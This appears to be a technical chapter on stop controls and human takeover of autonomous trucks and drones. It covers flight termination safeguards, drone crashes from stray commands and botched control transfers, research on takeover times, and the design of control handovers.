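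People in the programme also disagreed about responsibility. Ryan, the manufacturer leading the tests, had aborted a flight on Friday and decided to repeat it on Monday. The incident report found that Ryan had not followed the notification procedures for the revised mission. Some participants told Drezner and Leonard that Ryan had informed the right office at Edwards, but that the person who normally coordinated frequencies there was on leave. An Air Force spokesman said that nobody was to blame. Even a perfect notice to Edwards might not have reached Nellis, so the missing rule seems to have mattered more than the coordinator's absence.

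The loss, including the payload, was an estimated $45 million, and flight tests stopped for six weeks. The Air Force changed its frequency procedures and modified Global Hawk's termination arrangements. Edwards told the Range Commanders Council in a later survey that it still worried about signals from China Lake, Tonopah and Nellis, especially with high-flying drones.

### Guards, two-step commands and authentication

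Each safeguard on a stop control protects against a different kind of mistake. A switch cover would not have saved the drone, because the team at Nellis pressed its switches on purpose. According to NASA, the drone received both the ARM and DESTRUCT commands from the other range, so separating them did not help either.

| Protection | Prevents | Does not prevent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover or recessed button | A bump or a stray elbow | A deliberate press at the wrong time | The time to lift the cover |
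| Separate ARM and DESTRUCT commands | One slip, or one stray tone | A complete sequence from the wrong place | A second action, unless the officer arms early |
| Authentication | Commands from people without the code | A mistake by someone who has it | The time to send and check the code |
| Vehicle address | A valid command meant for another vehicle | An operator selecting the wrong vehicle | Slight |
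| Message counter | Replay of an old command | A new command sent in error | Slight |

In 1999, a vehicle address might have mattered more than secrecy, because Nellis was also preparing to fly a Global Hawk and could well have held any code that all Global Hawks shared. The digital message that the Range Commanders Council proposed in 2002 uses both a vehicle address and encryption. Its 64 encrypted bits include 16 to identify the range, four for the transmitter, 20 for the vehicle, 12 for a counter and only six for the command.

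Older tone systems took much longer to respond in their secure modes, which used longer patterns of tones. At Cape Canaveral, the receiver responded 262 milliseconds after the officer pressed the button in the ordinary mode, 1,060 in the secure mode for uncrewed vehicles, and 2,033 in the secure mode for the Space Shuttle. A vehicle moving at 400 miles an hour travels about 143 metres further before termination in the secure mode for uncrewed vehicles than in the ordinary mode, and the team has to allow for that in the safety margin. The delay also leaves less time for the officer, who may have only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide once the delay in sending a command is allowed for, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*.

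A digital code can be much faster. At an assumed 5,000 bits a second, sending 64 bits takes 13 milliseconds, although error correction, processing and the links between sites add more time.

More receivers offer a different kind of protection. Suppose each channel of a stop fails to act in one run out of 1,000 and acts unasked in another. If the channels fail independently, the results per million runs are:

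| Arrangement | Fails to act | Acts unasked |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two channels, either can stop the vehicle | 1 | About 2,000 |
| Two channels, both must agree | About 2,000 | 1 |
| Three channels, two must agree | About 3 | About 3 |

With two channels, the designer has to choose which error to reduce. Of these arrangements, only those with at least three channels can reduce both. None of them would have helped over China Lake, because every receiver on the drone would have decoded the same valid command.

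A stop can also be triggered by accident while one transmitter is taking over from another. In November 2001, a Strategic Target System missile was about 55 seconds into its flight from Kodiak, Alaska, when the range tried to transfer control of its termination receiver from a ground station to an aircraft. The transfer accidentally triggered the destruct system. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) records that the missile had been flying normally and within its safety limits. If possible, a team should make such transfers when an accidental stop would do little harm, and practise them beforehand.

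According to Tow (2011), in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, these two accidents led the ranges to develop the encrypted system. NASA and the Air Force accepted it for use at Edwards in March 2010, eleven years after the Global Hawk crash. Engineers had tested every error they could think of, run the whole system for 48 hours, and driven around the base to check reception. By March 2011, it had worked without failure in about 80 operations, half of them flights. On their own, 80 successes are only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the system is at least about 96% reliable, so the case for it depends heavily on the component tests.

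The balance between the two errors changes again when people are aboard, because terminating a flight by mistake can kill the crew as well as cost money. NASA warns that companies are adapting commercial termination units for crewed rockets, although the units were designed to protect the public and ground staff. They lack the controls needed to protect a crew from accidental activation during the ascent.

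Newer systems leave the decision to an automatic monitor on the vehicle, so they don't depend on a radio command. They still need safeguards against accidental activation. Agte and colleagues describe designs that can arm only during defined phases of a mission and in which no single hardware failure can set off the charges.

### Safety pilots on the X-62A

Safety pilots in the cockpit of the X-62A could disengage the AI flying it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023, an AI agent flew the aircraft in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles (1,900 kilometres) an hour. DARPA said the safety pilots didn't have to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

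The fact that nobody used the disconnect switch is encouraging about the AI, but it is weak evidence that the switch works in an emergency. It also doesn't show how often the aircraft's automatic monitor stepped in. The amount of new software is a strong reason to keep the switch separate from it, since a team that changes thousands of lines between flights could otherwise change the switch by accident.

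A safety pilot's disconnect doesn't depend on a radio signal, so another range can't trigger it by mistake. The pilot can also judge whether an intervention makes sense. Drezner and Leonard point out that on Global Hawk, nobody in the aircraft or on the ground could disregard the false command. But a safety pilot has to share the risk of the flight, and may also be slow or mistaken.

The X-62A kept this arrangement in the missile-evasion flights that The Aviationist described in 2026. Combat drones such as Anduril's Fury have no seat for a safety pilot, so stopping one from the ground depends on a radio link, which needs the protections that Global Hawk lacked.

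Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is the US Defense Department's general rule for armed systems. It does not cover an unarmed test aircraft or truck. The 2023 version requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to give feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. These requirements set no time limit for deactivation, so a weapon that takes six clearly labelled steps to switch off could arguably comply.

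## How long a person needs to take over

Even a fast stop button or disconnect switch does nothing until somebody uses it. How long that takes depends a good deal on how the operator finds out that something is wrong.

Sometimes the system gives *advance notice*. The driverless truck detects roadworks 150 metres ahead, sends a takeover request and keeps steering while the operator gets ready. In an *announced failure*, the warning comes at the same moment as the loss of control. For example, a camera cable breaks, the software disengages, an alarm sounds, and from that moment nobody is steering. In a *silent failure*, like the one at the cones, there is no warning.

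Taking over is hard even when an alarm announces the failure. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 40 people in a driving simulator, using a sound and a warning icon to tell them when the automation switched off. In 69% of cases the car drifted out of its lane, although all but one of the drivers thought they had taken over successfully.

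Most takeover research studies how drivers respond to a request to take control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Of these, 486 came from conditions with a takeover request, and 458 involved automation that doesn't require the driver to watch the road. Carmakers need these times because they want to sell cars in which the driver may read or watch a film until a request comes. Requests also make experiments easier, because researchers can measure the takeover time from the alert. When the automation fails silently, they first have to decide when the danger became visible.

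A safety operator will get some takeover requests, but a test team puts a person in the seat mainly to handle failures that the software misses. The team therefore needs to adjust the published takeover times somewhat before using them.

### From the alert to stable control

After a takeover request, a person has to notice the alert, look up at the road, put their hands and feet on the controls, understand the situation and make a first deliberate input before they can settle into stable driving. These steps overlap, and people don't always take them in this order.

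In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) timed several of these steps on a Swedish test track. Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving sat in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden driver steered from the back seat. The employees could read or use a phone or tablet. After about 30 minutes they got a takeover request, either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach a stationary balloon car. To take control, they had to press two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds.

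| Average time after the request | Request 9 seconds ahead | Request 18 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| A hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First look at the road | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes on the road to stay | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

People given 18 seconds to take over took about as long over most steps as people given 9, but they kept glancing elsewhere for longer. All 33 people avoided the balloon car. Three people in the 18-second group were slow to switch off the automation, two because they pressed the buttons wrongly at the first attempt and one because they had both feet up on the seat and a phone and a notebook to put away.

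Studies measure takeover time to different end points, which matters when a team compares their results. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, counts takeover time up to the first conscious input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Other researchers stop timing at a button press or when the hands return to the wheel. On the Swedish track, stopping when the hands returned to the wheel instead of when the buttons were pressed would have shortened the result by about two seconds.

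Having hands on the wheel is also poor evidence that a person is ready to take over. Liang and colleagues note that the time people take to reach the controls hardly changes between situations, perhaps because reaching is mostly a reflex. That time doesn't show whether they have understood what is happening. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, the experiment described earlier, keeping drivers' hands on the wheel did not prevent the crashes. A safety operator may keep both hands on the wheel all day, so a steering-wheel sensor mainly shows that the operator could steer.

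A takeover continues after the person's first input. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite on-road research in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to watching the road as they would in manual driving.

### What the averages measure

Researchers most readily quote an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, which Liang and colleagues take from Zhang and colleagues. It is the average of 520 averages from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and five used a real car.

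The 520 averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and much of that range comes from what the researchers asked people to do. In one experiment, participants had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds. In another, they got a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds. They may have been able to respond faster but had no reason to hurry. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* also reports much longer times when drivers were under no time pressure.

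Zhang and colleagues compared takeover times between conditions within the same experiments. People using a handheld device took 1.33 seconds longer than people without one. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Nearby traffic added about half a second.

The 2.72-second figure probably understates how long people would take in a real emergency. Participants who never responded had no takeover time, so the averages leave them out. 92 of the 129 experiments also tested the same people under more than one condition, so many of the takeovers were no longer a surprise.

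Test drivers on real roads seem faster still. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi studied road tests in California from 2014 to 2017. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) explains that the state's early disengagement reports had to include the time a driver took to resume control. The data cover 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. The faster companies must count for more in that average, because weighting all four equally would give at least 1.4 seconds.

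Training may explain part of the gap between 2.72 and 1.14 seconds, but differences in the task probably explain more. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model gives 2.15 seconds for a typical urgent request with a sound alert, when the driver is doing a visual task such as reading and doesn't have to supervise the car. The estimate falls to 1.62 seconds if the driver has to supervise, and to 1.95 seconds if there is no visual task. With both changes, it is about 1.5 seconds without special training.

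The remaining third of a second could come from practice, or from how the companies measured and reported their own times. Simulators may also slow people down a little, because nobody can get hurt in one.

Expertise can also change what people do before a takeover request. Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, through real traffic jams in a car with a hidden driver. The automation they were pretending to use would have allowed them to stop watching the road, but they still scanned the traffic and took control 43 times without a request. The researchers had told them to monitor the system, so it's hard to know how much of this came from their expertise.

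The Californian average is the more relevant of the two for a safety operator who is watching the road. However, it still describes a response to an alert, and an average is the wrong number for setting a safety margin.

### Visual, sound and vibration alerts

A better alert can save a little time. Liang and colleagues reproduce average takeover times from an experiment in which Yoon and others tested seven combinations of alerts in an urgent situation.

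| Alert | During a phone conversation | While watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration only | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound only | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

People responded about 0.4 to 0.5 seconds faster to any two alerts together than to a visual alert alone, and adding a third had no clear benefit. These differences are small compared with the variation between people, whose response times had standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.35 seconds.

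Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect when they compared conditions within experiments. People took control 1.41 seconds sooner after a sound or a vibration than after a visual alert alone, although each comparison rested on five studies or fewer. In the researchers' model, which uses all 129 experiments, removing the sound from the typical request raises the takeover time from 2.15 to 2.66 seconds. For planning, half a second seems a safer estimate of the time a sound saves than 1.4 seconds.

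People may not see a visual alert at all. In the simulator study by Favaro and colleagues, half the participants reported not seeing the warning icon on a 26-centimetre screen in the central console, even though the alert included a sound. A safety operator who is watching the road is looking away from the console, so the alert should use sound or vibration to get attention and the display to explain the reason. Vibration in the seat helps if the cab is noisy or the operator is talking on the radio.

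### The slow tail

Takeover times are *skewed* because nobody can respond much faster than a few tenths of a second, while a few people take very long. An average of 2.7 seconds therefore doesn't mean that five seconds is enough for nearly everyone. Researchers often describe such times with a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Pipkorn and colleagues used one for the times on their test track.

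Suppose takeover times have a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of the logarithm are then:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 / 2.7)²) ≈ 0.27, so σ ≈ 0.52

μ = ln(2.7) − σ² / 2 ≈ 0.86

The median takeover time is e^μ, or about 2.4 seconds, so half of all takeovers are faster than that. The times for slower takeovers can be calculated from the same two parameters.

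| Share of takeovers complete | Time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 s |
| 95% | 5.5 s |
| 99% | 7.9 s |
| 99.9% | 11.7 s |

Nearly 2% of takeovers take longer than seven seconds, a time budget researchers have commonly used for distracted drivers. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation fits these times badly. It would put only 0.2% of takeovers above seven seconds and nearly 4% before the alert.

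The standard deviation of 1.5 seconds is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues report 1.45 seconds, but that is the spread among the averages of experimental conditions, and the spread among people could be larger or smaller. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the standard deviations among people range from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds.

In 14 experiments that reported both a mean and a median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median. A lognormal distribution with that ratio and a mean of 2.7 seconds has a standard deviation of about 1.4 seconds, so 1.5 is at least plausible. The standard deviation strongly affects how many takeovers are very slow. About 0.2% exceed seven seconds if it is 1.0, and about 3% do if it is 1.8.

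At 40 kilometres an hour, the truck travels 30 metres during an average takeover and 88 metres during one at the 99th percentile. The data behind this curve leave out people who never responded, so it understates the longest takeover times and doesn't account for an operator who has fallen asleep.

### Time budget and buffer

The time budget has to cover more than the takeover time, because the first touch of the brake doesn't stop a truck. Liang and colleagues write it as:

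time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre and for errors in estimating the takeover time. The calculated buffer averages 6.00 seconds across ten studies that recommended a time budget, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

That six-second figure needs some caution because it reflects both what drivers needed and which budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was the longest one tried, or longer. Without one study that recommended 15 seconds, the average is about 5.3 seconds. In another experiment described in the review, which compared budgets of three, four, five and six seconds, four seconds were enough to meet the experiment's limit on collisions.

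A test team can calculate a minimum buffer for its own vehicle. If the operator responds by braking to a standstill, the buffer has to be at least the speed divided by twice the braking deceleration. The truck brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so at 40 kilometres an hour it needs a buffer of 1.9 seconds. Adding the 99th-percentile takeover time of 7.9 seconds gives a time budget of 9.7 seconds, and the truck has to detect the roadworks from about 108 metres away. At 80 kilometres an hour, the budget is 11.6 seconds and the distance about 258 metres.

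If the sensors only recognize roadworks from 60 metres, the same calculation gives a maximum speed of about 24 kilometres an hour. The team can lower the speed today, but extending the sensor range may take months. The calculation assumes that the truck holds its speed until the operator brakes. If the truck slows down by itself after sending the request, the operator has some extra time.

Very short time budgets do harm even when people respond quickly, because they tend to brake or steer too hard. Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger. When people get more time, they use some of it to check the mirrors or sit properly. An earlier survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Another review, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, estimates that each extra second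 of notice lengthens the takeover by 0.27 seconds, which would leave the operator nearly three quarters of that second as extra buffer.

If the time budget is very long, the operator may look up, see an empty road and take the request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that takeovers improve as the budget grows, up to a point, and then slowly get worse, but they haven't fitted this curve to data. The evidence is stronger for the improvement than for the decline, and part of the decline concerns comfort and traffic flow, which matter less in a test. The best budget is also hard to determine. Older drivers in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15, while researchers who tried budgets from 3 to 60 seconds considered 10 acceptable.

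For a test team, asking a person to take over too early is usually less harmful than asking too late, provided that the display shows the reason for the request and the distance to the problem.

### Fitting the budget to the operator

Because takeover times vary so much, Liang and colleagues want the system to predict how long each driver will need and give that much notice. A driver holding a phone would get more notice than one already watching the road. The system would then not have to give everyone the long notice that only a few people need.

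Takeover time is difficult to predict because many of the 23 factors that the review identifies affect one another. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals are well tested. The review's text describes cameras that track the driver's gaze as ready for use, but its table lists them as still emerging. Heart-rate monitors and similar devices are sensitive to noise and movement. Age would be easy to record but is of little help in prediction. Zhang and colleagues found that it had no consistent effect, possibly because older drivers compensate by being more cautious.

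Even a good prediction of takeover time would leave a long tail. If it removed half of the variance in the logarithm of takeover time, the 99th percentile for a typical operator would fall from 7.9 seconds to about 5.5, a real gain but still more than twice the median. Prediction also can't extend the sensors' range. If the truck recognizes the cones six seconds ahead, knowing that the operator needs ten seconds helps only if the truck uses that information to drive more slowly beforehand.

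Adjusting the warning time to how ready the person is seems more useful for private cars, where the driver may be doing almost anything, than for tests. If a camera shows that the operator isn't ready, it would be better to pause the test than to plan for a longer warning.

A simpler way to fit the test to the person is to measure each operator's takeover times on a closed course and choose a speed that allows for the slower times. Practice makes people faster, so an operator's first, unexpected takeover is probably the best guide to a real one, but the team can measure it only once.

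### When no alert comes

In a silent failure, the system never sends a takeover request, so a time budget doesn't help. The operator has to see the danger, realize that the software won't deal with it, and act. Realizing this is often the hardest part, because a truck that is about to brake looks the same as one that hasn't detected the obstacle.

In two test-track experiments, the car ahead moved aside to reveal an obstacle. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, the driver's own car gave no warning, and 28% of the drivers crashed. In the experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues, none of the 33 drivers who got a takeover request crashed.

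The missing alert can't be the whole explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues also tested 15 people using adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed but leaves steering to the driver. These drivers got no takeover request, and none of them crashed either. They knew that avoiding the obstacle was their job, whereas the drivers who crashed in the other experiment had expected the car to do it. The groups are small, so even with no crashes among 33 people, the true rate could be nearly 9%, though that is still well below 28%.

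Zhang and colleagues found that a takeover request shortened the average response by only 0.58 seconds compared with no request. This difference understates how much harder a silent failure is to handle, because the average covers only people who responded. In a silent failure, the main danger is that the operator responds too late or never.

Safety operators do have a hidden time limit in these cases, which runs from when the software should have acted to the last moment the operator can prevent the crash. If the truck normally brakes gently for an obstacle, at 1.5 metres per second squared, then at 40 kilometres an hour it starts braking 41 metres away. An operator who brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 10 metres to stop. That leaves 31 metres, or 2.8 seconds, for the operator to notice that the truck isn't braking and then press the pedal.

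If the truck normally brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it starts braking only 21 metres away, and the operator has 0.9 seconds to react. Even the Californian test drivers, who averaged 1.14 seconds after an alert, would usually have been too slow. Making new software brake early and gently is therefore a simple way to give the operator more time, as long as they are watching.

The team can also decide before the run when the operator should intervene. It might put a marker 30 metres before the roadworks and tell the operator to brake if the truck hasn't started to slow down by then. At that point the truck is one second late, and the operator has about 1.8 seconds left. Engineers can also time the response from the marker, since a silent failure otherwise has no clear starting point.

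Some of these interventions will be unnecessary, because the truck would have braked a moment later. Engineers can find out which ones by replaying the log in a simulator, so the team doesn't have to lose all of the data when it steps in early.

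## What happens when control changes hands

An operator who reacts in time can still lose the vehicle during the takeover. In April 2006, a drone was flying normally until its pilot moved control from one console to another, which shut off the fuel to its engine.

### A transfer in four steps

A test team can plan each transfer of control as a *protocol*, a fixed sequence of steps, each with a safe outcome if it fails. The protocol has to prevent the operator and the software from steering at the same time, and from each leaving the steering to the other. The truck protocol in this table is a working convention and does not come from a standard.

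| Step | What happens | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The truck sends a takeover request, or the operator brakes, steers or presses a button | If nobody answers a request, the truck pulls over |
| Readiness check | After a request, the truck checks that the operator is in the seat, watching the road and holding the wheel | The truck keeps control, slows down and repeats the alert |
| Transfer of each function | Steering, brakes and drive power pass to the operator together | A separate controller brakes the truck to a standstill |
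| Confirmation on both sides | The display shows "manual" for every function, and the operator confirms having control | The operator stops the truck and the run ends |

The readiness check should apply only when the truck issues a takeover request. If the operator brakes for a pedestrian, the truck must not wait for a camera to detect the operator's eyes.

Passing the check doesn't prove that the operator is ready, since drivers in the test-track experiment crashed while looking at the road. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses the driver's first steering and pedal inputs to estimate how badly they misjudge distances, how strongly they react to approaching objects and how late they act. In a test with 41 drivers, it detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and detected them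 earlier, than a version that did not update its estimates. A model like this could trigger help just after a transfer, but it can't be used to decide whether to allow one, because it relies on inputs the driver makes after taking control.

### Partial transfer and mode confusion

All functions should change over together because people easily lose track of a partial transfer. Suppose the operator at the cones grabs the wheel, and the software releases the steering but holds the speed at 38 kilometres an hour. The operator believes they have taken over the truck and expects it to slow down, since their foot is not on the accelerator. The truck stays at that speed until they notice.

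The opposite mistake is just as dangerous. The operator touches the brake to slow down a little and assumes that the truck will stay in its lane, but braking has also switched off the automatic steering. If the truck is pointing two degrees away from the direction of the lane at 40 kilometres an hour, it drifts sideways by 0.39 metres a second and crosses a line half a metre away after 1.3 seconds.

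Both are examples of *mode confusion*, in which a person acts as if the system were in a different mode from the one it is in. A display with a separate line for each function helps, but a startled operator won't read it. It seems safer for any override during a test to give the operator control of every function, so there is only one rule to remember. This increases the operator's workload at a bad moment, because they then have to control the speed as well as the steering.

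UNECE, the UN body that sets vehicle rules, regulates automated lane keeping systems, which control both steering and speed. When such a system switches off, simpler assistance functions could automatically take over some of the work. In 2021, regulators discussed a proposal on this question from two industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules. The car would feel much the same after the switch because it would still steer and hold its speed, but the UN regulation on driver assistance requires the driver to monitor the surroundings and the system at all times.

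### When the controls don't match

A *control mismatch* occurs when the position of the operator's wheel, lever or pedal doesn't match the command the system was giving. At the moment of transfer, the command jumps from one value to the other. If the software was holding 30% drive power and the operator's foot is off the pedal, the power drops to zero at once.

The same problem can arise when a driver takes over steering in a bend. In an experiment in *Adaptive automation*, some drivers occasionally had to take over from automatic steering, which was on for 76% of the driving time. Over the whole drive, they stayed closer to the middle of the lane than when they steered throughout, but they did worse in the periods when they had to steer themselves. The researchers suggest that one reason for the largest errors may be that the wheel wasn't always centred when drivers took over. This explanation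 is tentative because the largest errors did not differ significantly from those in manual driving.

The jump can also happen when control returns to the software. Suppose the truck's speed controller calculates drive power, from 0 for none to 1 for full, with this formula:

output = Kp × error + I

The error is the target speed minus the actual speed, and Kp sets how strongly the controller responds to it. The last term, I, is the *integral*. It builds up from past errors and supplies the steady power the truck needs even when the error is zero.

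The operator is holding the power at 0.30 by hand, the truck is 0.2 metres per second below its target speed, and Kp is 0.5. The controller's first term is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. For the output to stay at 0.30, the integral has to start at:

I = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

If the integral starts at 0, the power drops from 0.30 to 0.10 as soon as the software takes over. Suppose the integral grows each second by a tenth of the error, or 0.02. At that rate, it would need ten seconds to make up the difference. In practice, the power recovers sooner because the error grows as the truck slows down, but the driver behind may already have had to brake.

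Leaving the controller running in the background is no better. If the operator drives for a minute at 0.2 metres per second below the target, the integral grows by 1.2, and the truck goes to full power when the software takes back control. The controller should instead calculate the integral from the operator's output at the moment of transfer, a method called *bumpless transfer*.

A smooth start doesn't help for long if the target speed is wrong. After the truck has driven through the roadworks at 5 kilometres an hour, a target of 40 kilometres an hour gives an error of 9.7 metres per second. The output would start at 0.30 but begin climbing at almost 1 per second. The software should therefore set the target to the present speed and raise it gradually.

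Designers can prevent the commanded value from jumping when a person takes control. The system can block the transfer until the manual controls match the software's current commands. A motor can keep the lever in the position that matches those commands. Or the lever can have no effect until the operator moves it through the current value. Blocking the transfer is the simplest solution, but it suits a planned change better than an emergency.

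### The Predator B crash near Nogales

In 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was using a Predator B, a drone with a 20-metre wingspan, to watch the Mexican border at night. The manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots. A transfer of control went wrong during one of these operational flights, and the same could happen in a test.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot flying the aircraft and one for a Border Patrol agent operating the camera. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could transfer control to the camera console. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that this transfer changed the function of the condition lever.

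| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The camera operator normally left the lever in the middle, so before a transfer the pilot had to move it forward to match the lever on the failed console.

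A log in the ground station had recorded 16 console lockups since the previous December, including two just before this flight, according to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007). A technician had swapped the main processor cards between the consoles, which seemed to solve the problem, but the NTSB pointed out that a swap may only move the fault to the backup.

The accident pilot took over from a colleague at 3 a.m. on 25 April. His lower screen then went blank, and when it came back, the data from the aircraft had frozen. He told the agent he needed the other console, and the agent left the ground station. At some point he phoned his former instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp, while the technician told him twice to switch.

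The transfer checklist had five items: switch on stability augmentation, set the ignition to "hot", and match the fuel and propeller, speed, and power levers. The pilot recalled checking the stability augmentation and the ignition. He did not open the checklist, and he told investigators that he was in a hurry and did not match the levers. The procedure also called for pilots in both seats, with the technician acting as co-pilot, but the pilot did the transfer alone.

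Control changed hands at 3:32:57. One second later, the recorded data showed the lever in the stop position, and at 3:33:01 an engine-out warning appeared on a lower screen. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The warning tone was the same for every fault, and the technician thought it signaled the loss of the satellite link. The upper display, which would normally have shown engine data in red, was not set up for flying.

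The pilot concluded that the second console had locked up too. He and the technician shut off the ground transmitter, expecting the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet (4,600 metres) and fly a programmed route until they could regain contact. But without engine power it could only glide. To save its battery, it had also switched off its satellite link, which the automatic ignition needed. When the instructor arrived, he saw that the console's controls were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft was too low for radio contact. It crashed at about 3:50, within 100 yards (about 90 metres) of a house, and hurt nobody.

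The second console was working the whole time. The ground station kept receiving data until 3:35:03, so the pilot had about two minutes to find the lever. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. The crew of a similar drone had done so in July 2004, when the US Coast Guard lost an engine in the same way.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. Customs and Border Protection had allowed him to fly only with an instructor in the ground station. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no condition lever, and 27 on the Predator B. His training form listed handover procedures on the ground and in the air, but he had completed neither.

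The NTSB's first recommendation to the agency was nevertheless to change the design to prevent accidental engine shutdowns. That seems the right priority, because a checklist works only if somebody uses it, and the people who most need it are in a hurry. One proposal after the crash was to block the transfer when the levers on the two consoles are in different positions. This would have kept the engine running at Nogales, but if the block depends on data from the locked console, it could prevent a transfer when the pilot most needs one. The aircraft could instead hold its last fuel setting until somebody deliberately moves the lever on the console taking control.

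### The Global Hawk that flew 4,000 feet too high

On 6 August 2021, three pilots at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota lost an RQ-4B Global Hawk even though they had more than an hour to respond, compared with minutes for the pilot at Nogales.

The drone had been in the air for nearly 14 hours when the workstation of the crew flying its mission locked up at about 6:16 a.m. The accident board didn't establish why, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*, but the lockup coincided with several detailed status requests that the pilot had sent within a minute.

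The drone turned for home on a programmed route. The pilot was supposed to cut the link promptly so that the drone could descend and land by itself. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, the pilot cut it too late. The drone had stayed too high to land and had already begun a *missed approach*, a programmed loop for another attempt.

A second pilot and an instructor then took control from another station, which the second pilot was slow to set up. The pilot sent an altitude override instead of a new route. The drone kept following its missed-approach route, but about 4,000 feet (1,200 metres) above the planned height. Neither the pilot nor the instructor noticed this, and neither knew that they had to start a new route after the drone passed the start of its final approach for the second time. At that point the drone began to land, overshot the base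 and crashed in a field 6.8 miles (10.9 kilometres) north of the runway at 7:27.

This was a partial transfer of control. The pilot controlled the altitude, while the software controlled the route and decided when to land. Each did what it was set to do, but together their commands required the drone to descend to the runway faster than it could.

The Air Force attributed the accident to the pilot's incorrect commands and the instructor's failure to correct them. FlightGlobal's *USAF pins RQ-4B loss on crew error, control logic ignorance* lists the misunderstanding of the control logic alongside the crew's errors. In *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation (Abridged)*, the aviation safety charity CHIRP argues that because the pilots did not understand the logic, they fell further and further behind what the aircraft was doing. CHIRP's explanation is more useful to a test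 team than the official wording because it suggests a remedy. When an operator overrides one value, the display should show what the software will do next with the others. In this accident, a one-line message could have warned the crew that the drone would begin its landing 4,000 feet too high.

### Driving in the first seconds

Takeover time measures when a person starts to drive, but it doesn't show how well they drive. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) lists other measures that researchers use, including steering, braking, sideways acceleration, the distance to obstacles and the time left before a collision.

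*The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* reports an experiment in which drivers overtook a slower vehicle 12 times in manual driving and 12 times after taking over from partial automation. Their average speed was about the same in both conditions, but it fluctuated significantly more after a takeover. The effect was large (partial eta squared of 0.64, where 0.14 usually counts as large) and didn't shrink over the 12 repetitions. Practice may therefore make people quicker to take over without making their driving smoother.

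Urgency makes drivers steer less steadily. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* measured how often drivers reversed their steering direction. The rate averaged 8.9 in the least urgent of four scenarios and between 13.8 and 14.6 in the others. The standard deviation among drivers rose from 2.0 in the least urgent scenario to 4.0 in the most urgent, so an average is a less accurate guide to how any one operator will steer in an emergency.

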